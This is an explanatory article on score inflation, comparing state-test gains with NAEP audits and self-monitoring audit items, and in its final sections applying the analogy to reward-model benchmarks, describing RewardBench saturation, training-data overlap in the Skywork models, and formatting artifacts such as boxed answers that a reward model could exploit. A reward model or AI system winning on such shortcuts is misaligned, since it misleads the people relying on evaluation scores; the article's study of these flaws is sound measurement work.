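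Klein and colleagues had not compared the content of the two tests in detail, so they could not rule out that differences in content explained the larger gains on the state test. They replied by asking how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country. RAND, defending the paper in *The Release of Rand Reports Is Independent of Politics* (Los Angeles Times), agreed that larger gains on a state test are normal but said these were too large, at up to six times the NAEP gains. Neither reply shows how much of the gap came from differences in content.

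### Differences in skills and formats

Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, obtained results for individual test questions on both TAAS and NAEP. Jacob first compared trends on state tests and NAEP in several states and found considerable inflation, including in states with very different testing systems. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) puts the average discrepancy in Jacob's data at 0.08 SD every two years. In Texas, white fourth-graders' reading gains on the two tests differed by 0.18 SD over four years, or 0.09 SD every two years, which is close to that average.

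The analysis of individual questions then tested whether differences between the two exams could explain the Texas gap. In a made-up example, the state test is 80% arithmetic and 20% geometry, while NAEP is 40% arithmetic and 60% geometry. Students improve by 0.5 SD in arithmetic and 0.1 SD in geometry, whichever test they take. The state test rises by 0.42 SD (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) and NAEP by 0.26 SD (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1). Recalculating the NAEP gain with the state test's mix of topics also gives 0.42 SD, which eliminates the gap.

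Now suppose students improve by only 0.2 SD on NAEP's arithmetic questions. With the state test's mix of topics, the NAEP gain is then 0.18 SD, which leaves a gap of 0.24 SD. The mix of topics cannot explain this gap, because students have improved more on the state's arithmetic questions than on NAEP's.

Jacob found that several obvious differences between the exams did not explain why scores rose faster on TAAS than on NAEP. For example, NAEP included questions without answer choices and let students use calculators or rulers on many multiple-choice questions. Taken together, differences in skills and formats explained the gap for fourth-graders but not the trends for eighth-graders.

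Even when differences between the tests explain why scores rose more on TAAS than on NAEP, the TAAS gain can still include inflation. If fourth-graders improved most at skills that Texas chose to teach and NAEP tested less, the larger TAAS gain was real, which supports Grissmer's objection. If they improved mainly at answering questions in the TAAS format, they gained little of value outside the test, which supports Klein and colleagues. Jacob's result for fourth grade combines differences in skills with differences in format.

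For eighth-graders, differences in the skills and question formats on the two tests do not fully explain why scores rose more on TAAS than on NAEP. Practice with features of TAAS too specific for Jacob's categories to capture could have raised their TAAS scores. So could cheating, which Klein and colleagues note had occurred in some Texas schools. Eighth-grade mathematics was also where Texas's NAEP gains were close to the national average.

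## New York's audit questions inside the state test

New York's scores on its state mathematics test also rose much faster than its NAEP scores. Over the first three years of the state's testing programme, the eighth-grade average on the state test rose nearly seven times as much as the NAEP average did over the four years spanning that period. In fourth grade it rose about three times as much. If the units are comparable, transfer was about 14% in eighth grade and 33% in fourth. State law contributed to the problem by requiring New York to release every test question. Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards* explained that this made it easier for teachers to prepare students for the next test.

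In 2009 New York's education commissioner and the chancellor of its Board of Regents said publicly that the state's test results were misleading. They promised less predictable tests and supported research on score inflation. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, used this opportunity to try a new kind of audit that put its questions inside the state test. They already knew from NAEP that the scores were badly inflated, so they could check whether the new method detected the inflation.

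### Problems with a separate audit test

Koretz and Béguin (2010) proposed the method in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* because separate audit tests have weaknesses. NAEP's schedule leaves gaps, as in Texas. Changes in students' effort, or in which students a state excludes, can distort even a comparison of gains. NAEP also uses a different scale from state tests. A new test written for the audit would solve only some of these problems.

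People also disagree about how closely the results of two tests should match. Shortly after Congress passed No Child Left Behind, a law that tied penalties for schools to state test scores, NAEP's governing board asked a panel how NAEP could be used to check state results. The panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differ in format and difficulty. By that rule, New York's eighth-grade gain would have been confirmed even though the gain on NAEP was only a seventh as large. Koretz and Béguin object that a test's format is usually irrelevant to what people want to learn from the scores, so a difference in format does not excuse a gap between the results.

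Their alternative is the self-monitoring assessment, a high-stakes test that includes some audit items, which cover the same subject but avoid the patterns teachers have learned to expect. Students answer both the ordinary questions and the audit items on the same day, under the same conditions, so differences in effort or in who takes the test should matter much less. If results improve on the ordinary questions but not on the audit items, the scores are probably inflated.

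Koretz and Béguin considered making the whole test unpredictable instead, but thought it impractical. It would require writing a huge number of new questions and make it harder to put each year's scores on the same scale.

### How predictable questions inflate scores

Test writers often reuse topics and question designs, partly to make tests easier to compare from year to year and partly from a lack of time or imagination. Teachers notice the patterns, and test-preparation books point them out. Koretz and Béguin distinguish two ways, apart from cheating, in which teachers' responses can inflate scores: reallocation and coaching.

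Reallocation means moving teaching time towards the topics that count most on the test. To analyse its effects, Koretz and Béguin treat a score as a function of a student's performance on many elements, f(π₁, π₂, …). An element's test weight is the partial derivative ∂f/∂πᵢ, or how much the score changes when performance on that element improves slightly and nothing else changes. Its inference weight is its importance to the ability people want to measure. Nobody knows most inference weights exactly, but a made-up example shows why a mismatch between the two weights matters.

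| | Test weight | Inference weight | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.7 | 0.5 | +10 points |
| Geometry | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.2 | −10 points |

Teachers have moved time from probability, which the test leaves out, to algebra. The score rises by 7 points (0.7 × 10), but mathematical ability rises by only 3 (0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). The other 4 points are inflation, even though students have become better at algebra. Reallocation can also be useful, since dropping probability would not lower mathematical ability if its inference weight were zero.

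Coaching focuses on details of a test that don't matter to the ability being tested. For example, under the Pythagorean theorem, the squares of a right triangle's two shorter sides add up to the square of its longest side. Students can't work out most square roots by hand, so test writers usually choose triangles whose sides are all whole numbers. The ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 appear most often, and a test-preparation book for Massachusetts's tenth-grade test advised students to simply use these ratios and their multiples.

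Suppose a question gives the shorter sides of a right triangle as 6 and 8. A student who has memorised the ratio 3:4:5 can double it and answer 10 without knowing the Pythagorean theorem. If the sides are 4 and 7, memorised ratios do not help. A student who knows the theorem adds 16 and 49 and uses a calculator to find the square root of 65, about 8.1. Koretz and colleagues suggest using questions like the second one as audit items. A parallel form like the one in the 1991 district study would not reveal the memorisation if it used the same ratios.

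Unlike reallocation, coaching distorts results even within a topic. A coached student who has memorised two ratios looks competent at the theorem. In the reallocation example above, the algebra results were accurate and only the total was misleading.

The style of a question can affect how hard it is even when nobody is trying to coach students. Koretz and Béguin cite an experiment with mathematics questions from the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Questions that copied both the mathematics and the style of an earlier question were generally easier than questions that copied only the mathematics.

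### Four kinds of audit item

To find New York's patterns, Koretz and colleagues first compared the state's standards (its official list of what students should learn) with NAEP's frameworks and, in a grade that NAEP does not test, with Massachusetts's standards. New York's were considerably narrower. The researchers then studied the wording of each standard, counted how often it had appeared on the test, and grouped several years of questions by standard to see what recurred.

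Predictable narrowing can occur when a state chooses its standards, decides which ones to test, words them, or writes the questions. The researchers designed a type of audit item for each stage. The examples below are illustrations, not questions from the trials.

| Audit item | Example |
|---|---|
| Content outside the standards | The standards omit probability, and the item asks for the chance of drawing a red marble. |
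| A standard never tested before | The standards include estimating percentages, but no earlier test asked about it. |
| A slightly broadened standard | The standard covers adding fractions with the same denominator, and the item uses quarters and eighths. |
| A standard tested in a different way | Earlier graphs all showed lines sloping upwards, and the item shows one sloping downwards. |

Items on content outside the standards are the most controversial. Schools can reasonably say that the state never asked them to teach that content, an objection similar to Grissmer's about judging Texas by NAEP. Koretz and colleagues used these items only on some forms and identified the results that included them. The objection is much weaker for an item with a downward-sloping graph. If the standard is about understanding linear equations, students should be able to read graphs that slope either way.

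### Measuring inflation without a baseline

Audit items may be harder than ordinary questions, so a gap between the two does not by itself show inflation. Ideally, designers would include audit items in the test's first year, before teachers had adapted to it. Suppose students that year got 60% of ordinary questions and 50% of audit items right, and three years later got 75% and 55%. The gap would have grown from 10 points to 20, because ordinary results rose by 15 points and audit results by only 5.

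In the first year, though, designers cannot know which patterns will recur or which ones teachers will use. Teachers may also learn to recognise audit items that stay the same. Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several sets at the start and rotating them. If designers add audit items later, they can study old tests and preparation books first, but they lose their baseline.

The state's usual method of comparing years does not remove score inflation. States repeat some questions from one year to the next and use them to put both tests on the same scale. If 60% of students answer a repeated question correctly one year and 70% the next, the method treats the change as a gain in ability, even if coaching made the question easier. The inflation then becomes part of the new scale. Good results from before a test has any stakes do not solve this problem either. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition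 Chapter 16* (2026), a testing handbook chapter, endorses Koretz's argument that validity evidence gathered under low-stakes conditions is inadequate for accountability uses.

One solution is to give both kinds of question to students elsewhere who have not prepared for the test, as the 1991 study did with its matched test. Another is to compare groups within the state. If coaching causes part of the gap, the gap should be larger for students whose teachers had more reason to coach them.

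Koretz and colleagues used the second approach. Their most important comparison involved "bubble students", who had scored just below the state's "Proficient" mark the year before. A small improvement would take these students over the mark and help the school's results, so teachers had an incentive to focus on them. Earlier research had found that such students made more progress on high-stakes tests but showed no similar advantage on low-stakes ones.

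Suppose that, without coaching, every group would get 60% of ordinary questions and 50% of audit items right. Coaching then adds 12 points to bubble students' results on ordinary questions and 8 points to everyone else's. The gap between ordinary and audit results grows from 10 points to 22 for bubble students and 18 for everyone else. Researchers who don't know the original gap can't tell how much of either figure is inflation, but the 4-point difference between the groups is evidence of some inflation.

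Koretz and Béguin describe an earlier study that used similar reasoning in Kentucky, which reused some test questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, students at schools with larger gains did somewhat worse on new questions, relative to reused ones, than students at other schools. The pattern did not appear in reading. The new questions were not designed as audit items and resembled the old ones, so practice may have helped with both.

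### The New York trials

Self-monitoring assessments are politically difficult because everyone in the school system benefits from large gains, and audit items can only reduce the reported gains or leave them unchanged. New York had admitted that there was a problem, which helped the researchers get access to the state's tests. They ran three mathematics trials, each covering the same three grades.

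| | Field test, June 2011 | Operational test, 2011 | Later operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Small random samples | Samples near 200,000 | Large samples |
| Audit items per student | 6 | More than in the other trials | At most 4 |
| Kinds of audit item | All four | Standards never tested before | All four |
| Test counted | No | Yes | Yes |

The field test was a separate statewide exercise for trying out new questions. The researchers inserted their six items at random positions in its forms. They worried that students would make little effort on it, so for the later trial they put audit items into the operational test, which counted. The state divided schools into four representative groups and gave each group a different form with its own trial questions. The operational test included many more students, but each form had room for at most four audit items.

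The 2011 operational trial was unplanned. New York had lengthened its test and added questions on standards it had not tested before, and the researchers treated the added questions as audit items. These worked as an audit in two of the three grades, though only weakly in one of those two. Across all three trials, the audit items worked as expected in many comparisons. The gap between ordinary and audit results was related to school poverty and to whether students had scored just below the Proficient mark, both of which earlier research had linked to test preparation or score inflation. But a number of comparisons showed no such relationship.

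Koretz and colleagues warn that the trials had a severe conservative bias, meaning that the design tended to hide inflation. One reason is that the trials compared groups. In the example above, coaching inflated results on ordinary questions by 12 points in one group and 8 in the other, but the difference between the groups was only 4. If half the benefit of coaching also carried over to the audit items, results on those items would rise by 6 and 4 points, and the visible difference would shrink to 2. As with the correlations across Texas schools, inflation that was equal everywhere would not show up at all, so a null result does not show that scores are sound.

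The small number of audit items made detection harder still. Suppose the difference between groups averages 4 points across all possible audit items but varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 6. With four items, the standard error is 6/√4, or 3 points, however many students take the test, so the trials could easily miss the 4-point difference.

At least one possible error works in the other direction. If the ordinary questions are too easy for strong students, as they may have been on TAAS, the gap for weaker students looks large by comparison, even without coaching. The scores used with the 2011 field test were bunched near the top, but this was less of a problem in the other two trials because the state had broadened its test. The relationship with bubble students is therefore more convincing where it also appeared in those trials.

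A shortage of students is unlikely to explain the weak and null results in the 2011 operational trial. If 20,000 students in a grade had scored just below the mark and their individual gaps had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of their average gap would be about 0.2 points. Similarities among students in the same school would make it somewhat larger, but still small. The choice of audit items is a more likely cause. The state picked them because they covered standards new to the test, and the researchers had no say in the choice.

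On a good audit item, coached students do worse, relative to ordinary questions, than students who learned the subject properly. New content does not guarantee this. If every teacher had skipped an untested standard, all students might do badly on it, and the gap between their results on it and on ordinary questions would not depend on how much coaching they had received. If the new standard relied on skills that teachers had drilled for other questions, coached students could do well. For example, a question about the perimeter of a right triangle might be new to the test but still use the 3:4:5 ratio that students had drilled.

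New content in a familiar style can also be unusually difficult. In the GRE experiment, questions that looked like earlier ones but tested different mathematics were generally harder than questions that tested the same mathematics, whether or not those looked like the earlier ones. Koretz and Béguin suggest that the familiar style might have distracted people from the content. If so, a low score on such a question could come from confusion as well as a gap in knowledge.

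A better audit item keeps the mathematics the same but changes a pattern that students could have exploited. Researchers have since reworded benchmark questions for reward models in much the same way. Koretz and Béguin recommend pairing each audit item with the ordinary questions that keep the original pattern. For the Pythagorean theorem, this would mean comparing results on triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5 with results on triangles whose longest side is not a whole number. Researchers would still need results from students who had never practised the ratios to separate the effect of memorising them from the effect of harder arithmetic.

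## How far state gains matched national gains, 2009 to 2024

Texas and New York had unusually large gains on their state tests, so their results may not be typical. More ordinary states are hard to study. Cech (2008), in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB*, reports Koretz's complaint that officials often turned away researchers who asked to check a state's scores for inflation. The individual cases that researchers did manage to study vary widely.

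### Kentucky, Chicago and No Child Left Behind

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test with rewards and sanctions for schools. The legislature required the test to reflect NAEP's frameworks, so the objection that the two tests cover different material is weaker than in Texas. The test relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, which many people expected to be harder to coach than multiple-choice questions. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about 0.75 SD on the state test in two years but not at all on NAEP. After three years, mathematics gains in fourth and eighth grade were about a quarter as large on NAEP as on the state test.

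Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP did rise later, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. The standard error of that change was 2.1 points, so the gain of 5.9 points could plausibly have been as small as 2 or as large as 10. Lauress Wise also found that the share of students left out of the NAEP average because of disabilities or limited English had grown from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the extra 5% would have scored 40 points below everyone else, leaving them out raised the average by 2 points, a third of the gain.

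In 1996–97, Chicago's school district began to hold back third-, sixth- and eighth-graders who scored too low on the commercial Iowa Test of Basic Skills, and it put schools with weak reading scores on probation. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that by 2000 scores on the Iowa test were about 0.3 SD higher in mathematics and 0.2 SD higher in reading than earlier trends and changes in the student population would predict. Other large Midwestern cities had no such rise. Chicago's students also took a state test with no comparable consequences. Their scores on it did not jump, and after adjusting for existing trends, Jacob estimated that the policy slightly lowered them.

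The apparent lack of transfer depends on counting only the gain above the earlier trend, because Chicago's state scores were already rising before the policy began. *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob's own summary in Education Next, reports that the two tests improved by roughly the same amount from the beginning to the end of the decade. Comparing scores with the earlier trend is the better way to judge the policy, but it requires that trend to be a sound guide, and in Chicago it may not have been. Before 1996 the state test was the one that newspapers reported, so its scores may have been inflated too. If that inflation faded once schools turned to the Iowa test, the decline could have hidden a real gain. Scores in the 1991 district fell in a similar way on the test it had abandoned.

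Jacob also compared answers to identical Iowa questions before and after the change. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on computation and number concepts but only 1.7 on estimation, data interpretation and problem-solving. The Iowa test puts more weight on computation than the state test does. In reading, students improved about equally on all types of question, but they gained 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and only 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob attributes this to students concentrating for longer because the test now counted. The parallel form in the 1991 study provided a check on effort, but the Chicago comparison had none, so we don't know how much of the gap between the two tests came from effort.

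High stakes can also produce real gains. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) used NAEP scores to estimate the effect of the law, which imposed test-based sanctions nationwide from 2002. Because the law applied to every state at once, Dee and Jacob compared states that had no similar rules before it with the roughly half that did, where it changed less. They projected each group's earlier NAEP trend forward and measured how far later scores departed from it, counting both an immediate jump and any change in yearly growth. If scores rose further above their trend in the states without earlier rules, the law was the likely cause.

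Dee and Jacob estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.22 SD. Other versions of their analysis gave 0.15 to 0.26 SD, depending mainly on how they treated states that had adopted their own rules shortly before the law. Their main estimate for eighth-grade mathematics was 0.10 SD, which could have been chance, and they found no convincing gain in reading. The fourth-grade gain was on NAEP, so it was probably real. However, we can't calculate a transfer rate from it, because Dee and Jacob did not measure how much the law raised scores on the states' own tests. If those scores rose by 0.66 SD, for example, only a third of the gain transferred to NAEP.

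### Pairing state and NAEP changes

In a much larger comparison, reardon and colleagues paired changes on state tests with changes on NAEP between 2009 and 2024. NAEP normally tests fourth- and eighth-graders in reading and mathematics every two years, so each state can supply four pairs of changes per period, one for each combination of grade and subject.

The federal data on state tests give only the number of students in categories such as "basic" and "proficient". The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the mean and spread of scores from these counts, which avoids the problems with comparing pass rates. They dropped any period in which a state had changed its test or moved its pass marks. This left only 26 of 204 possible pairs between 2013 and 2015, when many states were adopting new tests. For the main estimates they also left out 2019 to 2022, which covered three years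 and the pandemic.

Deciding which pairs to drop could have biased the result. A large gap between the two tests may mean that a state changed its test and the change was not recorded. But researchers who investigate only large gaps will find reasons to delete some of them, including some that reflect real inflation. The team therefore mixed pairs whose gaps exceeded 0.15 SD with pairs whose gaps were below 0.05 SD, and checked the documents without knowing which were which. They found a few unrecorded test changes, all among the large gaps, which suggests that they based their decisions on the documents rather than the size of the gap.

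This left 628 pairs, of which 327 were from 2015 onwards. All changes are in SD per two years.

| | Since 2009 | Since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change on state tests | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Average change on NAEP | 0.014 | −0.008 |
| Average gap | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Correlation of true changes | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Reliability of NAEP changes | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Gains on state tests exceeded NAEP gains by about 0.05 SD every two years. Ho, one of the three researchers, had earlier found a gap of 0.08 SD for 26 states between 2003 and 2005, the same as Jacob's average for the 1990s. A gap of 0.05 SD is small, equivalent to moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Over ten years it would add up to 0.25 SD, more than the main estimate of No Child Left Behind's effect on fourth-grade mathematics, though many states change tests before inflation can build up for that long. The gap was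 about zero from 2011 to 2013, and between 0.04 and 0.06 SD in each of the three periods used since 2015.

Transfer is not a useful measure for such small changes, though the gap is still easy to interpret. Since 2009, transfer has been 0.014 / 0.060, or 23%. Since 2015, it has been −20% because the average NAEP score fell slightly while state scores rose, and a negative share of a gain is meaningless.

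The correlations are between true changes, meaning score changes on the two tests without the noise that the researchers could estimate. A correlation of 0.61 means that states with larger gains on their own tests tended to have larger NAEP gains, but with many exceptions. State test gains account for about 37% (0.61²) of the variance in true NAEP gains.

### Reliability of the audit

Measured NAEP changes are much noisier than state changes because NAEP tests a sample of students in each state, while states test nearly everyone. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured changes that is real:

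reliability = variance of true changes / (variance of true changes + variance of errors)

Reliability is the share of the variation in states' measured changes that reflects real differences between states rather than noise. For NAEP changes since 2015 it is 0.38, so most of the variation came from which students happened to be sampled.

This does not make NAEP a poor test. A state's true score rarely moves much in two years, and the measured change combines the errors of two samples. Since 2015 the true changes have had a standard deviation of only 0.032 SD across states, while the typical error in a measured change was 0.046 SD. (These two figures give a reliability of 0.33. The reported 0.38 is probably higher because it averages over samples that differ in precision.)

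With this much noise, an audit can falsely indicate inflation or miss it. Suppose a state gains 0.05 SD on its own test and its students have truly improved by 0.05 SD on NAEP's material. If errors follow a normal curve, there is about a one-in-seven chance that NAEP will show no gain or a loss, making the entire state gain look inflated. If the students had not improved on NAEP's material at all, there would be the same chance that NAEP would show a gain of at least 0.05 SD, making the inflated state gain look sound.

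For one state in one period, the gap has to reach about 0.09 SD (1.96 × 0.046), nearly twice the average gap of 0.049 SD, before noise in NAEP becomes an unlikely explanation. Averaging over many states reduces this noise. If the 327 pairs were independent, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.005 SD. Pairs from the same state are probably not independent, but the average gap would still be clearly above zero if the standard error were three times as large.

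A small audit of reward models has the same weakness. With 500 preference pairs and accuracies near 85%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.3 percentage points if their errors are independent. If true gains vary across models with a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability of the audit gains is 2² / (2² + 2.3²), or 0.43.

### Predicting an audit gain

NAEP measures the right quantity, but its results are noisy. State tests measure the wrong quantity but are more precise, so a state's gain on its own test can still help to estimate its NAEP gain if one discounts the state-test gain by the right amount.

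Let x be a state's observed gain on its own test and N its true gain on NAEP. The aim is to find the straight line, a + bx, that predicts N with the smallest average squared error. For any slope b, the best choice of a makes the errors average zero, so the line must pass through the two averages:

predicted N = average N + b × (x − average x)

The average squared error of this prediction is

Var(N) − 2b × Cov(N, x) + b² × Var(x)

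Here Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when states with larger gains on one test tend to have larger gains on the other. The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to b is zero, so −2 Cov(N, x) + 2b Var(x) = 0, and

b = Cov(N, x) / Var(x)

Since 2015 the covariance has been 0.00168 and the variance of observed state gains about 0.0075, which gives a slope of about 0.22. For a state that gains 0.15 SD on its own test, the predicted NAEP gain is

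−0.008 + 0.22 × (0.15 − 0.041) = 0.016

or about 0.02 SD. Statisticians call this a shrinkage estimate because it pulls extreme results towards the average.

Subtracting the average gap from the state's 0.15 SD gain would have given a prediction of 0.10 SD, about six times the formula's prediction. Subtraction works for a state with an average gain, but 0.15 SD is well above average. State gains vary much more than true NAEP gains (standard deviations of about 0.086 and 0.032), so a very large state gain usually includes a large part that does not carry over to NAEP. On these figures, the formula predicts a NAEP gain only if a state gains more than about 0.08 SD on its own test.

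The following table compares the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of five ways to estimate a state's true NAEP gain since 2015.

| Estimate | Typical error (SD) |
|---|---|
| State gain as reported | 0.087 |
| State gain minus the average gap | 0.072 |
| NAEP gain as measured | 0.046 |
| Shrinkage estimate from the state gain | 0.025 |
| Shrinkage estimate from both gains | 0.022 |

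A biased test can predict NAEP gains better than NAEP itself, but much of the improvement comes from shrinkage towards the average rather than from the state tests. Assigning each state the average NAEP change for its grade, subject and period, regardless of its own results, would give a typical error of only 0.032 SD, because true changes differ so little between states. Using state results reduces this to 0.025 SD. The formula also needs NAEP data to estimate the averages and the covariance, so it can replace a missing audit only after many earlier ones.

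Using the formula for a new period assumes that the relationship between the tests has stayed the same. To check this, Reardon and colleagues fitted the formula to some periods and used it to predict measured NAEP changes in others. For 2022 to 2024, the predictions typically missed by 0.041 SD, no more than the noise in NAEP would produce even if the predictions were perfect. For 2017 to 2019, they typically missed by 0.064 SD, while noise alone would produce only about 0.041 SD. The predictions themselves must have been off by roughly 0.05 SD, which is worse than using NAEP alone.

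### Linking error

The main estimates assume a reliability of 0.99 for state changes, which treats them as almost free of error. This is too high, because using different repeated questions to link one year's test to the next would have produced a slightly different scale. This linking error shifts the results of all students in a state together, so testing more students does not reduce it.

The researchers could not find estimates of linking error in the states' technical reports. They instead used an estimate from a study of a state test with 44 repeated questions, which suggested an error variance of 0.002 to 0.004 for a two-year change. The typical error would then be 0.045 to 0.063 SD, at least as large as the sampling error in NAEP. Estimating averages from a few score categories adds more error.

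Adding an error variance of 0.004 to the model lowered the reliability of state changes from 0.99 to 0.48 and raised the estimated correlation between true changes on the two tests from 0.61 to 0.87. Under that assumption, states' true gains on the two tests are much more closely related than the main estimates suggest. The predictions barely changed, because the slope depends on the total variance of observed state gains, regardless of how much of it is error.

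The average gap also stayed at about 0.05 SD. Linking errors should raise some states' gains and lower others', so they cannot easily explain why state gains are higher on average. Coaching on the repeated questions could push the errors upwards in every state, but that would be a form of inflation.

Linking error affects how widely the gap seems to vary. If state changes are nearly error-free, the true gap has a standard deviation of about 0.07 SD. Assuming a normal curve, scores would then have risen faster on NAEP than on the state test in about a quarter of cases. With the largest linking error, the standard deviation is about 0.04 SD and that share falls below a tenth. Some states may appear free of inflation only because chance error from their repeated questions lowered their measured gains.

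### Content as well as inflation

The average gap alone does not show what caused it, and Reardon and colleagues do not treat all of it as inflation. As in Texas, part of it could come from good teaching of a curriculum that NAEP only partly covers. Koretz cites research that found only modest overlap between NAEP and the Common Core standards, which many states adopted during this period.

Two tests can show different trends even when nobody is coaching students. In Iowa in the 1970s, according to Koretz, scores fell nearly twice as fast on a test for eighth-graders as on another test that the same cohorts took a year later. More recently, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose considerably faster on the main version of NAEP than on a separate version designed to track long-term trends. Koretz says such differences are usually modest, but they might still explain a gap as small as 0.05 SD.

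Since 2015, the average gap has favoured state tests in both subjects and both grades. Random differences in content would favour NAEP about as often, so the cause must be systematic. It could be inflation, or schools teaching what their state requires. The reading results give some support to the idea that content matters. State tests of English sometimes include writing, which NAEP's reading test leaves out, and true changes on the two tests were less closely related in reading than in mathematics. The average gap was also slightly larger in reading, at 0.05 to 0.06 SD compared with about 0.04 in mathematics, but that difference is too small to conclude much from.

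Even with perfect information about content, people could disagree about which gains to count. Jacob argues in Education Next that getting better at adding fractions is worthwhile for children even if it does not raise their scores on another test. That is a fair defence of Chicago's teachers, but that improvement does not show whether the children have become better at mathematics as a whole.

Differences in test content are a much less convincing explanation for Kentucky's early results. The state had built its test around NAEP's frameworks, and the gap between state and NAEP gains in fourth-grade reading was about 0.75 SD in two years, 15 times the recent average.

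## RewardBench and RewardBench 2

From 2024, RewardBench was to reward models roughly what a state test is to schools. Developers competed for places on its leaderboard, but there was no independent test to check their gains, as NAEP does for schools. In June 2025, much the same team released RewardBench 2, which uses new prompts. Developers of earlier reward models could not have prepared for it, so it can serve as an audit of those models.

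### Building RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench mostly from existing data sets, choosing pairs in which one response was better for a reason people could check.

| Section | Pairs | Typical chosen response | Typical rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a weak model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers the prompt | Reads well but answers a slightly different prompt |
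| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics | Code with a bug, or a faulty solution |

The overall score averages the section scores, and within Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally. The 447 mathematics pairs therefore determine one eighth of the score on the four sections. The original formula also included a fifth section of older test sets at half weight.

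The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) ranked Starling-RM-34B first in *RewardBench*, the post that launched the leaderboard. By the time of the paper, which covered more than 80 models, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B led with 89.0. Top scores then rose further, partly because the formula changed. In their 2024 paper on the Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues averaged only the four main sections, which raises ArmoRM's score to 90.8 without any change in the model. Their own best model led in October 2024 with 93.8. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B later reached 95.1, and a model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series reached 97.8 in July 2025, when the leaderboard had 166 entries.

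A reward model that scores 97.8% gets only about 65 of the 2,985 pairs wrong, which leaves later models almost no room to improve. This saturation can happen without any inflation. Developers still use the benchmark. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturation and as favouring certain training data, but reports results on it because it remains popular.

### The Skywork overlap

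In autumn 2024, Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, found that many prompts in the training data for the first Skywork models also appeared in the benchmark. He published the details as natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

Most of the matches came from Magpie Ultra, a public data set that Liu and colleagues had included in theirs. Its creators gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and had it generate both the user prompts and the responses. Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts, which the model then reproduced. If so, the prompts could have entered Magpie Ultra without anyone copying them from the benchmark.

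Lambert's script flagged any two prompts that shared a run of at least seven words. It found 673 matches among RewardBench prompts, equal to 23% of the benchmark, and 530 of them were in the Reasoning category. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the script checks each source of training data separately and can count a prompt more than once.

In response, Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra to make version 0.2 of their data, then retrained both of their models. RewardBench 2 did not exist at the time, but later tests on it allow a comparison of the models before and after the change.

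| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts that match RewardBench | 5,402 | 445 |
| RewardBench prompts with a match | 673 | 460 |
| 8B model, RewardBench | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| 27B model, RewardBench | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| 8B model, RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| 27B model, RewardBench 2 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

The labels 8B and 27B give the models' sizes in billions of parameters. Version 0.2 removed 92% of the training prompts that matched benchmark prompts, but about two thirds of the affected benchmark prompts still had matches. Liu and colleagues thought the remaining overlap was probably harmless, and the scores hardly changed when they removed it too.

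Both overall RewardBench scores rose after the overlap was removed, and Reasoning rose by 0.5 and 2.0 points. If the overlap had inflated the scores, removing it should have lowered them, especially in Reasoning. The overall increases are about one standard error, so they may be chance, but the results give no sign that the overlap had helped. One likely reason is that only the prompts matched. Magpie Ultra paired them with Llama's responses, so the models had not seen which of RewardBench's responses was the right one.

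Liu and colleagues suggested that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench. If so, removing them would have fitted the training data more closely to the benchmark. The declines on RewardBench 2 are consistent with this explanation but too small to support it. Other models that the team trained on further-filtered data scored up to 96.8. The team held these models back for more testing and wrote that it did not know whether the high scores came from overfitting or better judgment.

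Lambert added a warning flag to the leaderboard for models known to have used the overlapping data. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, pointed out that such a flag gives developers a reason to hide their training data, since outsiders can only find overlap in data they can see. The Skywork data was not unusual, as the same method matched 800 RewardBench prompts to an older public collection of 700,000 pairs.

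### Artifacts in the pairs

RewardBench has flaws that could raise scores even without overlap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), a paper from Nvidia, described two of them and concluded that the benchmark was no longer relevant for the best reward models.

The first is in the mathematics pairs, where the chosen solutions use a typesetting command to put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading with the word "Answer". A reward model could get these pairs right just by preferring boxes. Since mathematics makes up one eighth of the score, going from guessing to perfect accuracy on it would add 6.25 points to the total. In October 2024, that was more than the gap between ArmoRM and the best Skywork model.

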